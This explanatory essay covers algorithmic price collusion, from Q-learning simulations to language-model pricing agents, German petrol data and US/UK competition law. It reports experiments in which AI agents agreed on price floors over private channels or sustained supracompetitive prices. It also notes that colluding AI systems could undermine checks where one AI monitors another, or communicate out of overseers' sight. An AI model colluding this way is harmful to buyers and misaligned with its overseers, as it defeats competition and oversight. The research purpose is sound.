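# Lessons from algorithmic collusion for governing populations of profit-driven AI agents

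## What is algorithmic collusion, and why does it bear on governing AI agents?

Algorithmic collusion is the usual label for pricing programs reaching supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the competitive level. Airlines and hotels have let software adjust their prices for decades, and online marketplaces have spread the practice to small sellers. These programs are typically designed only to maximize their owners' profits. The worry is that several of them in one market may settle into charging supracompetitive prices without any human proposing it. Economists disagree about whether this is collusion in the strict sense.

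The term "algorithmic collusion" covers several kinds of conduct. *AI and collusion* (2026), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), distinguishes four, following the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. In the first, rivals agree on prices themselves and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. In the second, rivals give confidential data to a shared pricing provider, which then steers them all. In the third, each rival runs a program that predictably follows another's price increases and responds to its cuts. In the fourth, each rival tells a learning program to maximise profit, and the programs may arrive at coordinated prices by themselves. The poster sellers plainly broke the law, but it is much harder to say whether the fourth kind is illegal. The fourth is also the one that resembles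 a population of autonomous AI agents.

### Why two sellers might not undercut each other

The idea that prices can stay high without an agreement is older than pricing software. The example here uses the market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), whose experiment began the current debate.

Two sellers set their prices at the same moment, see what the other charged, and do it again, with no fixed last round. Both products have quality 2 and cost 1 to supply. A third number, μ = 0.25, measures how different the products are in customers' eyes; the closer it is to zero, the more readily customers switch to the cheaper one. Under the logit formula, a standard description of demand, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

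q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 in the denominator stands for buying from neither. Seller 1's profit is its margin times its share, (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

The competitive price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Economists call this the one-period Nash equilibrium. A seller that raises its price a little earns more per sale but loses some customers, and under this formula the two effects balance when the margin equals μ/(1 − q). If both sellers charge 1.473, then (2 − 1.473)/0.25 is 2.108, e^2.108 is about 8.23, and each seller gets 8.23/(8.23 + 8.23 + 1) = 0.471 of the customers. The balancing margin is 0.25/(1 − 0.471) = 0.473, which is the margin they already have, so neither can gain by changing its price alone. Each earns 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223.

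The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. A single owner of both products would lose profit when customers stop buying, but not when they switch between the two. Its best margin is therefore μ/(1 − 2q) = 0.25/0.270 = 0.925, which gives a price of 1.925. Each product earns 0.337, about 50 per cent more than before, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27 per cent.

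But 1.925 does not hold by itself. If one seller stays there, the other does best by dropping to about 1.662.

| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own share | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 |
| Undercutting a rival at the monopoly price | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.622 | 0.412 |
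| Staying at the monopoly price while undercut | 1.925 | 1.662 | 0.217 | 0.201 |

In a market that opened only once, that temptation would settle the matter, and both would end at 1.473. Repetition changes this, because a rival can respond. Suppose both sellers follow a rule that economists call a grim trigger: charge the monopoly price as long as both have always done so, and after any cut return to the competitive price for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping to the monopoly price is worth 0.3375 × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or 0.3375/(1 − δ). Undercutting brings 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in every later period, which is worth 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ). Keeping to the monopoly price is at least as good when

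δ ≥ (deviation profit − monopoly profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

= (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742 / 0.1888 ≈ 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues put the same threshold at about 40 per cent. In their main experiments they set δ at 0.95, far above it. At that value, restraint is worth 6.75 and undercutting 4.65. The threat to punish undercutting by returning to the competitive price is also believable, because once both sellers expect that price, neither gains by charging anything else.

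Sellers still need a way to reach the high price. Charging 1.473 forever is also stable, as are many prices in between, and a seller that raises its price alone loses customers. People can solve this problem by talking. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), two widget merchants meet in a tavern and plan to raise prices together, but give up the plan because price-fixing is illegal. Carrying it out would have been explicit collusion, in which rivals restrain competition by communicating and agreeing. In tacit collusion, rivals sustain supracompetitive prices without an agreement because each expects a rival to punish it for undercutting. The law has been fairly lenient toward tacit collusion, partly because people are thought to be bad at it.

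### The experiment that began the debate

Calvano and colleagues asked whether programs could collude. Others had already put learning programs in simulated markets, but Calvano and colleagues examined both how high prices went and how the programs would react to a price cut.

Their programs used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. One can picture the estimates as a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. In the main version a program could choose among 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, and its situation was the pair of prices from the period before. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. After each period the program revises one cell, the one for the price it has just charged:

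new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts. As a made-up example, suppose α is 0.15 and a program values a certain price cut at 6.40. It makes the cut and earns 0.41, a good profit for one period. But the rival responds, and the best the program can now expect from its new situation is 6.00. The latest experience is worth 0.41 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.11, so the estimate falls to 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × 6.11, or about 6.36. After enough repetitions, the cut stops looking attractive, even though each cut earned a good profit in the period it was made.

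Most of the time the program charges the price with the highest estimate in its row. It also picks prices at random, constantly at first and less often over time, because otherwise it would never test most cells adequately. The researchers gave the programs no information about demand, no way to exchange messages and no instructions about rivals. Each program treated the other seller's price as just a feature of the situation.

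For each setting they ran 1,000 separate markets and let each run until neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. They then measured profits with an index:

profit index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. It lay between 0.70 and 0.90 across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, and was 0.85 in the combination studied most closely. In the worked example, 0.85 means a profit of 0.320 for each seller. If both sellers charge the same price, they earn this at about 1.77, which is only about 65 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits rise more slowly as prices approach the monopoly level, so the index makes prices look closer to that level than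 they are.

High profits could still mean that the programs had simply learned badly. An earlier study of Q-learners, by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, had found restrained competition even among programs with no memory of past actions, which cannot punish anything. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that punishment needs. Programs without memory made only modest extra profits. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, just under the threshold worked out above, the index fell to 0.16, and the coarse grid of prices alone could account for about 0.12 of that. (Lowering δ still further nudged the index up a little, which theory does not predict; they put it down to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

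After the programs had settled, the researchers also forced one of them to undercut the other for a single period and left the other to follow what it had learned. The other program cut its price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, the most common shared price, it cut its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and from 1.78 it reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by some 3 to 4 per cent.

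This punishment is milder than a grim trigger, because prices stay well above 1.473 and the programs eventually raise them again. They more or less have to, since a program that experiments will sooner or later undercut by accident, and a pair that never raised prices again would stay at low ones. After a small forced cut, both programs went even lower in the next period before recovering, which is hard to explain as mere drift back to a resting point.

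The finding has held up in at least one recent re-test. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran Q-learners in the same pricing game, forced one to cut its price in a copy of the running market, and compared the copy with the untouched original. The rival's price fell by 1.3 times the size of the cut, and the cut was unprofitable. They define collusion by this enforcement and treat the index as a measure of outcomes only, so under their definition a study that reports only high prices has not shown collusion.

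More sellers weakened the effect. The index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Part of the fall may reflect poorer learning, because the table grows from 3,375 cells to around 50,000 with a third seller and over 750,000 with a fourth. With more exploration, three sellers reached about 0.75. Early laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, though in some later experiments groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs. Random entry and exit by another firm weakened the effect more than any other change tested. The index fell below 0.60, and undercutting was then profitable in a good share of cases.

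At the midpoint of the grid, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. If a period lasted one minute, that would be more than a year and a half of trading, with supracompetitive prices for part of that time and a great many random prices along the way. Profits started to rise well before the end, and a firm could train its program in simulation, where a whole run takes seconds of computing time. But simulated training may carry over poorly to new partners at first. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had already settled with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

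So the experiment shows only that algorithmic collusion is possible. The paper describes its conclusions as tentative and lists what the experiment left out. The main omissions are rivals that run different kinds of program and lasting shocks to one firm's costs, which would make it hard to tell an innocent price cut from a hostile one. The paper still argues that the result should worry competition authorities, because the programs leave no trace of concerted action.

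### Why people concerned with AI agents took it up

Most work on AI safety asks whether a single system does what the people it works for want, which is the narrow meaning of alignment. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment in this sense is not enough once many agents interact. They distinguish three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fall into conflict, and agents may cooperate where people need them to compete. They call the third kind collusion, and markets are their standard example.

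The pricing experiment is an unusually clear case of it. Each program did what its owner asked and raised its owner's profit. The loss fell on customers, who had not instructed any of the programs. Making each program serve its owner more exactly would not lower the price and, if anything, might raise it. Across the grid, Calvano and colleagues found slightly higher profits where the programs came closer to playing their best replies, though the correlation was weak, at 0.12.

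When programs were re-paired, a program that had earned near-monopoly profits with one partner at first earned little more than competitive profits with another. The high price depended on the particular pair and their history together, so an examiner who tested either program alone could easily have missed it. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers more generally for testing AI systems in isolation when the systems will interact in use.

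They add that collusion also matters outside shopping, because several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe have one system check another's work, which fails if the two cooperate to undermine the check. They also expect the line between explicit and tacit collusion to blur, since agents may pass information in forms that people would not recognise as communication.

It is unclear how far the comparison holds. A Q-learner starts with no knowledge and needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A language-model agent, which acts through a general-purpose language model and follows written instructions, has already been trained on a great deal of text about business, so it may not need to discover the advantages of high prices by chance. It can also read, write and negotiate. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on AI collusion is either speculative or confined to simple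 settings. The CMA thinks the present use of such agents may be modest, but identifies fully autonomous price-setting agents as a risk.

### Three levers

A society can discipline many profit-driven agents in three ways. It can leave them to compete, in which case undercutting, new entrants and customers who shop around would keep each agent's gains in check without anyone inspecting how it works. It can use the law, which lets authorities or injured buyers act after the event on what the agents did or caused. Or it can constrain the agents or their surroundings before harm occurs, through design constraints or marketplace rules. A design constraint is a rule on how an agent is built, trained, instructed or supplied with data. A marketplace rule is enforced by the platform, exchange or buyer that hosts the agents. These approaches overlap in practice, since a court can order a design change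 and a marketplace can be laid out to strengthen competition.

Algorithmic collusion is awkward for all of them. The programs in the experiment were competing in the sense that each pursued only its own profit. They contained no forbidden instruction that a designer could delete. Collusion law forbids agreements to restrain competition, but high prices as such are lawful. In the UK, the CMA explains, the main prohibition applies only where firms' conduct amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination. The regulator has one way around this. Through a market investigation, it may be able to remedy coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding. Outcome-based rules, which would attach liability or penalties to measured results such as prices or harm to buyers without proof of agreement, are mostly still proposals.

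## When does competition keep profit-driven agents in check?

Competition keeps a seller's prices in check when a rival can profit by undercutting them. In the Q-learning experiment, undercutting became unprofitable once the programs had learned to respond to it, but that was a simulated market with two programs of the same kind. Real markets often have more sellers, who may run different software, and some are people. Any of these differences might restore the pressure on prices.

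### Petrol stations and online shops

The most direct field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on stations' margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, so the software could continuously monitor rivals' prices and learn from them.

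Nobody outside the firms knew which stations had bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, describe the method in a 2023 article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of a station's pricing, which were how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of the four fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, which fits the vendors' account of when they began selling widely.

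Stations that buy software may differ from those that do not. For example, a manager who expects good trading might be more willing to buy it, and margins would then rise for reasons unrelated to the software. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. They used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, because head offices sometimes help stations pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. This estimate would be misleading if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

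A higher margin need not come from weaker competition, since software may simply predict demand better. But then a station with no local rival should gain too, and Assad and colleagues found increases only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. There the increase was almost 40 per cent compared with markets where nobody had. (That is 40 per cent of the margin. If a station made 10 cents on a litre, the price would go up by about 4 cents.)

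In the fully automated markets, stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Some of this increase comes from the method, which used speed of response as one of four signs of adoption. The difference between cuts and rises does not come from the method, and it looks like the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found in simulation. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any station or vendor. They also could not see which program each station ran, so two stations counted as adopters may have used the same vendor.

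One rival without the software was apparently enough to keep margins down, but evidence from online retail points the other way. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that retailers update prices at regular intervals, some far more often than others, and that the fast ones respond quickly when a slow one changes its price. In their model, one firm's speed advantage is enough to raise prices at every firm.

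Prices can rise above the competitive level without any threat. Suppose that in the two-seller market from the worked example, where the competitive price is 1.473, one seller reprices once a week and the other within seconds. The slow seller knows that the fast one will always respond with its own most profitable price. The slow seller's best choice is then to charge 1.64, to which the fast one responds with about 1.55. The slow seller earns 0.237 a period instead of 0.223, and the fast one gains more, earning 0.295. Both prices rise even though each seller only does what is most profitable for itself.

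It is not clear why a single adopter made no such difference in German petrol. Perhaps stations without the software could already see their rivals' prices and react within the day, so the adopter's speed advantage was too small to matter. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by the economist Musolff that documents repricing patterns on Amazon's marketplace that are consistent with tacit collusion. Most field evidence here cannot support a stronger claim, because researchers see the prices and have to guess at the programs that set them.

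### Does a larger number of sellers help?

Adding sellers lowered the profit index in the Q-learning experiment. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, repeated the exercise in the same market with language-model agents. The agents were copies of an open model with about 32 billion parameters, made by distilling the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller one. Each round, an agent received its costs, its previous plan, up to 100 rounds of prices and results, and an instruction to maximise discounted profit, but not the demand formula. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each condition had ten runs.

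Two agents told to care only about the present settled at the competitive price of 1.47, while two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled at 1.80, which the researchers report as 22 per cent above the competitive level. They give 36 per cent for three patient agents, 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five. All of these percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, but that price falls as sellers are added, so the figures for three or more agents need correcting. Lee gives a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers, and the same formula yields 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

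| Patient agents | Price reached | Reported rise | Competitive price for that number | Rise above it | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest seller) | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

By this measure, the corrected figures show that four agents did about as much harm as two. Three agents settled on exactly 2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers. They may have found it by experiment or chosen it because it is a round number. One agent's stated reason for charging 2.00 was that its competitors did.

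With five agents, even the lowest price in the last round was typically about 15 per cent above the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues report this lowest price when prices did not settle. They conclude that collusion fails to emerge with five agents, because prices never stayed within the 5 per cent band for long enough. Adding agents made prices less stable, and adding more than three also lowered them, but prices did not fall to the competitive level within 1,000 rounds.

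In a pricing game described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each sought their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls both results collusion and offers the second as an example of what happens when agents all act alike.

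Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed price floor, because sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price when they compete fiercely. The matching would suggest collusion if the shared price was above the competitive price, but Anthropic's description of the game includes only the fact that prices matched. The two experiments also differ in other ways. Keppo and colleagues' agents knew their own costs and saw rivals' past prices, whereas at least one of Anthropic's agents knew that everyone paid the same wholesale price, which makes a common price easier to find. A listings board also gives sellers a visible price to copy, and a different model might copy it more readily.

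It is still unclear whether eight agents would keep prices well above the competitive level without communicating. A safer conclusion is that the number of sellers matters less for these agents than it did for people in the early laboratory experiments.

### Does a mixture of agents help?

Identical agents may find it easy to predict each other, and real sellers would rarely be identical. Keppo and colleagues therefore varied one thing at a time in the two-seller market. When a patient agent faced one that cared only about the present, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.62. In the run they describe in most detail, the patient agent settled at about 1.65 and the other at 1.60, close to the prices of the slow and fast sellers in the example above. The prices may be similar because a patient seller can lead a rival that simply takes the best immediate profit part of the way up without making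 any threat.

When one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could not, the average was 1.58. Their explanation is that an agent that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it. Let ρ be the chance that a rival detects a cut. The patience needed to sustain the monopoly price then becomes

δ ≥ (deviation profit − monopoly profit) / [(deviation profit − monopoly profit) + ρ × (monopoly profit − competitive profit)]

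The threshold is 0.39 with ρ = 1, as in the worked example, 0.56 with ρ = 0.5, and 0.87 with ρ = 0.1. But the agents' δ was 0.95, and at that value the formula allows high prices to survive even if a cut has only about a 3 per cent chance of being noticed. An agent that cannot see its rival's price can still notice a cut when its own sales drop. So the theory predicts the direction of the effect correctly but probably doesn't explain it. The agents' written explanations suggest that the agent without data simply chose 1.60 early and stayed there, while the other learned to price just below that.

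Competition seemed to keep agents in check best when they used different kinds of algorithm. Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learners against each other and then paired one with a language-model agent. Prices never settled, and the lowest price at the end averaged 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it continued. The language-model agent would hold its price to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner's price kept jumping, and the language-model agent eventually cut its own.

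This result needs caution for two reasons. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also did badly at first with new partners of their own kind, and they needed far more than 1,000 rounds to recover. The Q-learners here may also have been badly trained. Under the schedule that Keppo and colleagues state, they make only about 250 random choices in total, very few for a table of thousands of cells. A badly trained rival would disrupt high prices for a while whatever kind of algorithm it ran.

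Pairing agents of different sizes did not help. An agent with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion took more than twice as long to settle as two large ones, but still reached a price of 1.78, with the larger agent anchoring the price and the smaller following. When the researchers repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs each, diversity protected buyers much less. Two patient agents reached 2.31, a patient and an impatient one 2.00, and two with unequal data 2.09. The mixed pairs did lower prices, but all three prices were above the monopoly price of 1.93.

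None of these tests paired language models from different companies, probably the most obvious kind of diversity in a real market. Lee tested such pairings in markets with four sellers. The agents ran on the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Each agent had to maximise long-run profit, and saw a table of the last 20 rounds plus a short note it had written to itself. Lee tested every market in which all four sellers used the same model, every market split evenly between two models, and the market in which each seller used a different model. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the results below come from the last 50 rounds of each run.

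| Four-seller market | Mean profit index | Mean price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
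| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The all-GPT markets have a negative profit index because prices usually drifted far above the monopoly price of 2.05 and drove customers away, hurting both sellers and buyers. Looking at the index alone would therefore be misleading. Averages also obscure large differences between runs. Half of the all-DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled well above it.

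Mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the index and single-model markets 0.40, a gap that chance could easily produce. Which models were present did seem to matter. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. For about 30 rounds the agents changed their prices, mostly downwards, and then Gemini and Claude agents almost stopped. When a market with Gemini in it settled, the price was usually high. In the market with one agent of each model, rivals pulled the opening price down, and half the runs ended near the competitive level. None of the differences for particular mixtures is statistically significant after Lee's main correction for testing seven at once, though the one-of-each result is significant on a secondary test. The pattern is therefore suggestive, and a new generation of models could change it.

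These high prices also persisted even though agents rarely punished undercutting. After round 30, a Gemini agent newly undercut by a rival lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude agent 18 per cent. Competition failed in these markets partly because agents stopped looking for a better price. By Lee's figures, a seller that drops to 1.50 while three rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

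Agents that priced slightly lower than their rivals earned more. In markets split between Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek agents 1.79. This lower price earned the DeepSeek agents a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini agents. Across all pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini, which kept the market price high, therefore earned the least of the three models that profited from it, much as slow retailers do worse than fast ones. The owner of a lower-priced agent gains much more with such a rival than without one, since the DeepSeek agents' profit index was only 0.24 in markets where they competed with each other.

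The two papers conflict less than their summaries suggest. Keppo and colleagues found that differences in patience, data and type of algorithm weakened high prices, and Lee varied none of these. Keppo and colleagues came closest to mixing models when they tested two model sizes, and high prices survived, as they often did in Lee's mixtures. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues of two-seller markets, in which pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs on one model. Both papers found that one participant that keeps changing its prices, a Q-learner in one case and GPT in the other, can stop a market from settling. Keppo and colleagues treat a failure to settle as the end of collusion, but prices were high in several of Lee's unsettled markets.

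Changing the model that runs the sellers could matter more than adding a seller or two. In the same market with four sellers, the profit index ranged from −0.15 to 0.79 depending on which single model ran all of them. If Keppo and colleagues' four agents all charged their average price, their index would be about 0.57.

### Markets where some sellers stay human

The petrol results suggested that one rival without software can hold prices down. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) work out mathematically how much one such rival could lower prices. In their model, N sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to supply. Each seller picks a price between 0 and 1 every round, and the lowest-priced seller takes the whole market, or splits it if there is a tie, so the competitive price is practically 0. The agents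 begin in an equilibrium of the repeated game, where none could gain by changing its strategy alone, and threats of retaliation may be holding the price at 1. Then one owner goes back to setting prices by hand, while the remaining agents keep their strategies.

The model represents this person as a no-regret player. Over a long game, such a player earns about as much per round as it would have by always charging the best single price, given what its rivals actually charged. Many simple methods of trying prices and keeping the ones that work have this property.

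The price need not collapse at once, even though the human newcomer undercuts the agents and sets off their threats. The agents might threaten to drop their prices only to 1/N, which is enough to deter each of them because each was already earning that much. The human would then sell just below 1/N forever.

But there is a limit to how high the price can stay. Suppose the human ends up earning c a round. A fixed price p would have won every round in which all rivals charged more than p. If the human has no regret, that could not have earned more than c, so rivals' lowest price exceeds p in at most a share c/p of the rounds. Adding this up over all possible prices gives

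average market price ≤ c + ∫ from c to 1 of (c/p) dp = c × (1 + ln(1/c))

The lowest-earning seller made at most 1/N in the original equilibrium, and it could not have earned more by going manual, since no seller in an equilibrium can gain by switching. Setting c = 1/N therefore gives a ceiling of (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.52 with five, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. The ceiling has the same form, up to a constant factor, for any seller with at most the median profit. So one seller going manual guarantees low prices only in a market with many sellers.

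The ceiling falls as humans replace more of the sellers. With M humans, it is M/e^(M−1), which is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. This holds for any number of agents, whichever sellers the humans replace and whatever strategies the agents follow.

The result for a single human has two exceptions. If the seller with the highest profit switches to manual pricing, the price can stay near 1, because the agents' threats may have been aimed mainly at each other. More worryingly, agents that recognise the human and adjust can also keep the price near 1, regardless of how many sellers there are. They are no longer bound to the threats that sustained the old equilibrium and kept the human's earnings low. This second case becomes the more realistic of the two as agents get better at telling whom they are dealing with.

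The assumption about people is also doubtful. The theorem is about sellers that keep taking profitable opportunities, whether or not they are human. A program that keeps testing lower prices may be a no-regret player, but a shopkeeper who copies the price across the street is not. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory studies by Werner and by Normann and Sternberg in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. These results fit the paper's argument but don't test its formula.

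### Would a real population of agents compete?

Competition seems to work when at least some sellers keep looking for profitable price cuts, the other sellers do not recognise and accommodate them, and there are too many sellers to buy off each one with a share of the profit. New entrants also help, as they did in the Q-learning experiment, but having many brands of software is a poor substitute for these conditions.

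Competition is unlikely to keep agents in check when they are built on only a few models, at least in small markets. Anthropic found that agents sharing a model often make the same choice even when they have very many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a software project independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and instructions and will not all be Claude. But if two sellers in one town buy the same pricing product, their agents would share much of their history and instructions too. Regulators do not know how often competing sellers use the same product, and Clark and Ershov propose a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

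Owners also have reasons to remove the differences that protect buyers. In the run with a patient and an impatient agent, the impatient one earned about 0.30 a round, calculated from the demand formula. If its owner had instructed it to be patient and prices had risen to the usual 1.80, it would have earned about 0.33. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether firms would deliberately make their systems more alike for this reason. Firms could do so without conspiring, since each owner could discover separately that a patient agent earns more.

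Competition is more likely to keep profit-driven agents in check in large open marketplaces with many sellers and easy entry. But the evidence for this depends on at least one seller continuing to undercut the others, and several of the language models tested so far stopped trying to do so within about 30 rounds.

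## What can competition law reach when no human agreed to anything?

If competition leaves prices too high, buyers may turn to the law, but they must usually show that the sellers agreed to something. Pricing agents may produce high prices without any agreement.

The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In a mid-2026 essay, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that each of the three requires an agreement between at least two independent actors. Courts treat price-fixing agreements between rivals as illegal "per se", which means nobody has to prove harm. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by examining whether they actually harmed competition.

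European law goes slightly further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and so does the UK's equivalent, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998. In a concerted practice, rivals knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but without reaching a definite agreement. They must still have some contact, either directly or through a third party. A private email about next month's prices may be enough, even if nobody promises anything.

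Authorities rarely find a written cartel agreement, so they often have to infer that there was an agreement. Similar prices alone are not enough, so American courts also look for "plus factors", further facts that point to an agreement. Hovenkamp gives the example of exchanging price information, which can support a finding of price fixing even when the exchange itself is lawful.

### Why following a rival's price is lawful

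Economists noticed this gap in the law long before pricing software existed. Hovenkamp quotes Tibor Scitovsky, who wrote in 1941 that firms learning from experience will sooner or later "act as though in combination with one another". But courts let a seller watch its rivals and match their prices, as long as it decides to do so independently.

One reason is that a court would struggle to say what the seller should do instead, as the American lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962. In the two-seller market from the worked example, a seller's most profitable price is 1.473 if its rival charges 1.473, and 1.662 if its rival charges 1.925. A court that told the seller to ignore its rival's price would therefore forbid the calculation that leads it to undercut. The court could order it to charge 1.473, but that would be price regulation. The court would need to know costs and demand, and to revise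 the figure whenever they changed.

Similar prices also have innocent explanations. When crude oil becomes more expensive, for example, every petrol station raises its prices. A rule against matching prices would catch many firms that had done nothing wrong.

Turner's argument is weaker for software than for people, because an owner can change what data a program receives or how it responds, while a manager cannot forget a rival's price. Some scholars would ban certain kinds of pricing algorithm.

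### When people agree and software carries it out

The easiest cases are those in which people made the agreement. Two British poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace, and although they used software to carry out the agreement day to day, the case rested on the agreement itself.

These cases are also easier to discover because the people involved can report them. One of the poster sellers reported the cartel and avoided a fine. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that confess to exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and up to £250,000 to anyone who informs on a cartel. These offers are much less useful if an agent has learned to keep prices high by itself, since its owner may not know there is anything to report.

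### Landlords who share a vendor

Sometimes competing sellers never speak to each other but all deal with the same software vendor. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub and the sellers as the spokes.

Suppose that each seller reports its costs, prices and sales to a pricing vendor, which sends back aggregated figures. Hovenkamp treats this as an information exchange, which is often lawful because markets can work better when sellers know the conditions. He thinks the arrangement becomes illegal price fixing if the vendor also gets each seller to commit to charging the price it recommends. On his view, it does not matter that the vendor sells nothing in the market, because the Sherman Act does not specify who must do the agreeing. American courts generally also look for some understanding among the sellers themselves, called the "rim" of a wheel that has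 the vendor as its hub. For example, each seller might join because it expects the others to join.

The largest case of this kind concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to large landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in its case against the property manager Willow Bridge, landlords gave RealPage confidential records of rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The software used these records to recommend rents to competing landlords. The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025.

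In the RealPage case, the Justice Department made two claims under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The first was that sharing the data was itself unlawful, because the landlords together held enough of the market to harm renters. The second was that landlords had agreed with RealPage to align their prices. This second claim goes further than Hovenkamp's test because it does not require landlords to have promised to charge every recommended rent. The department argued that adopting the software was likely to align landlords' prices, and that the landlords understood this.

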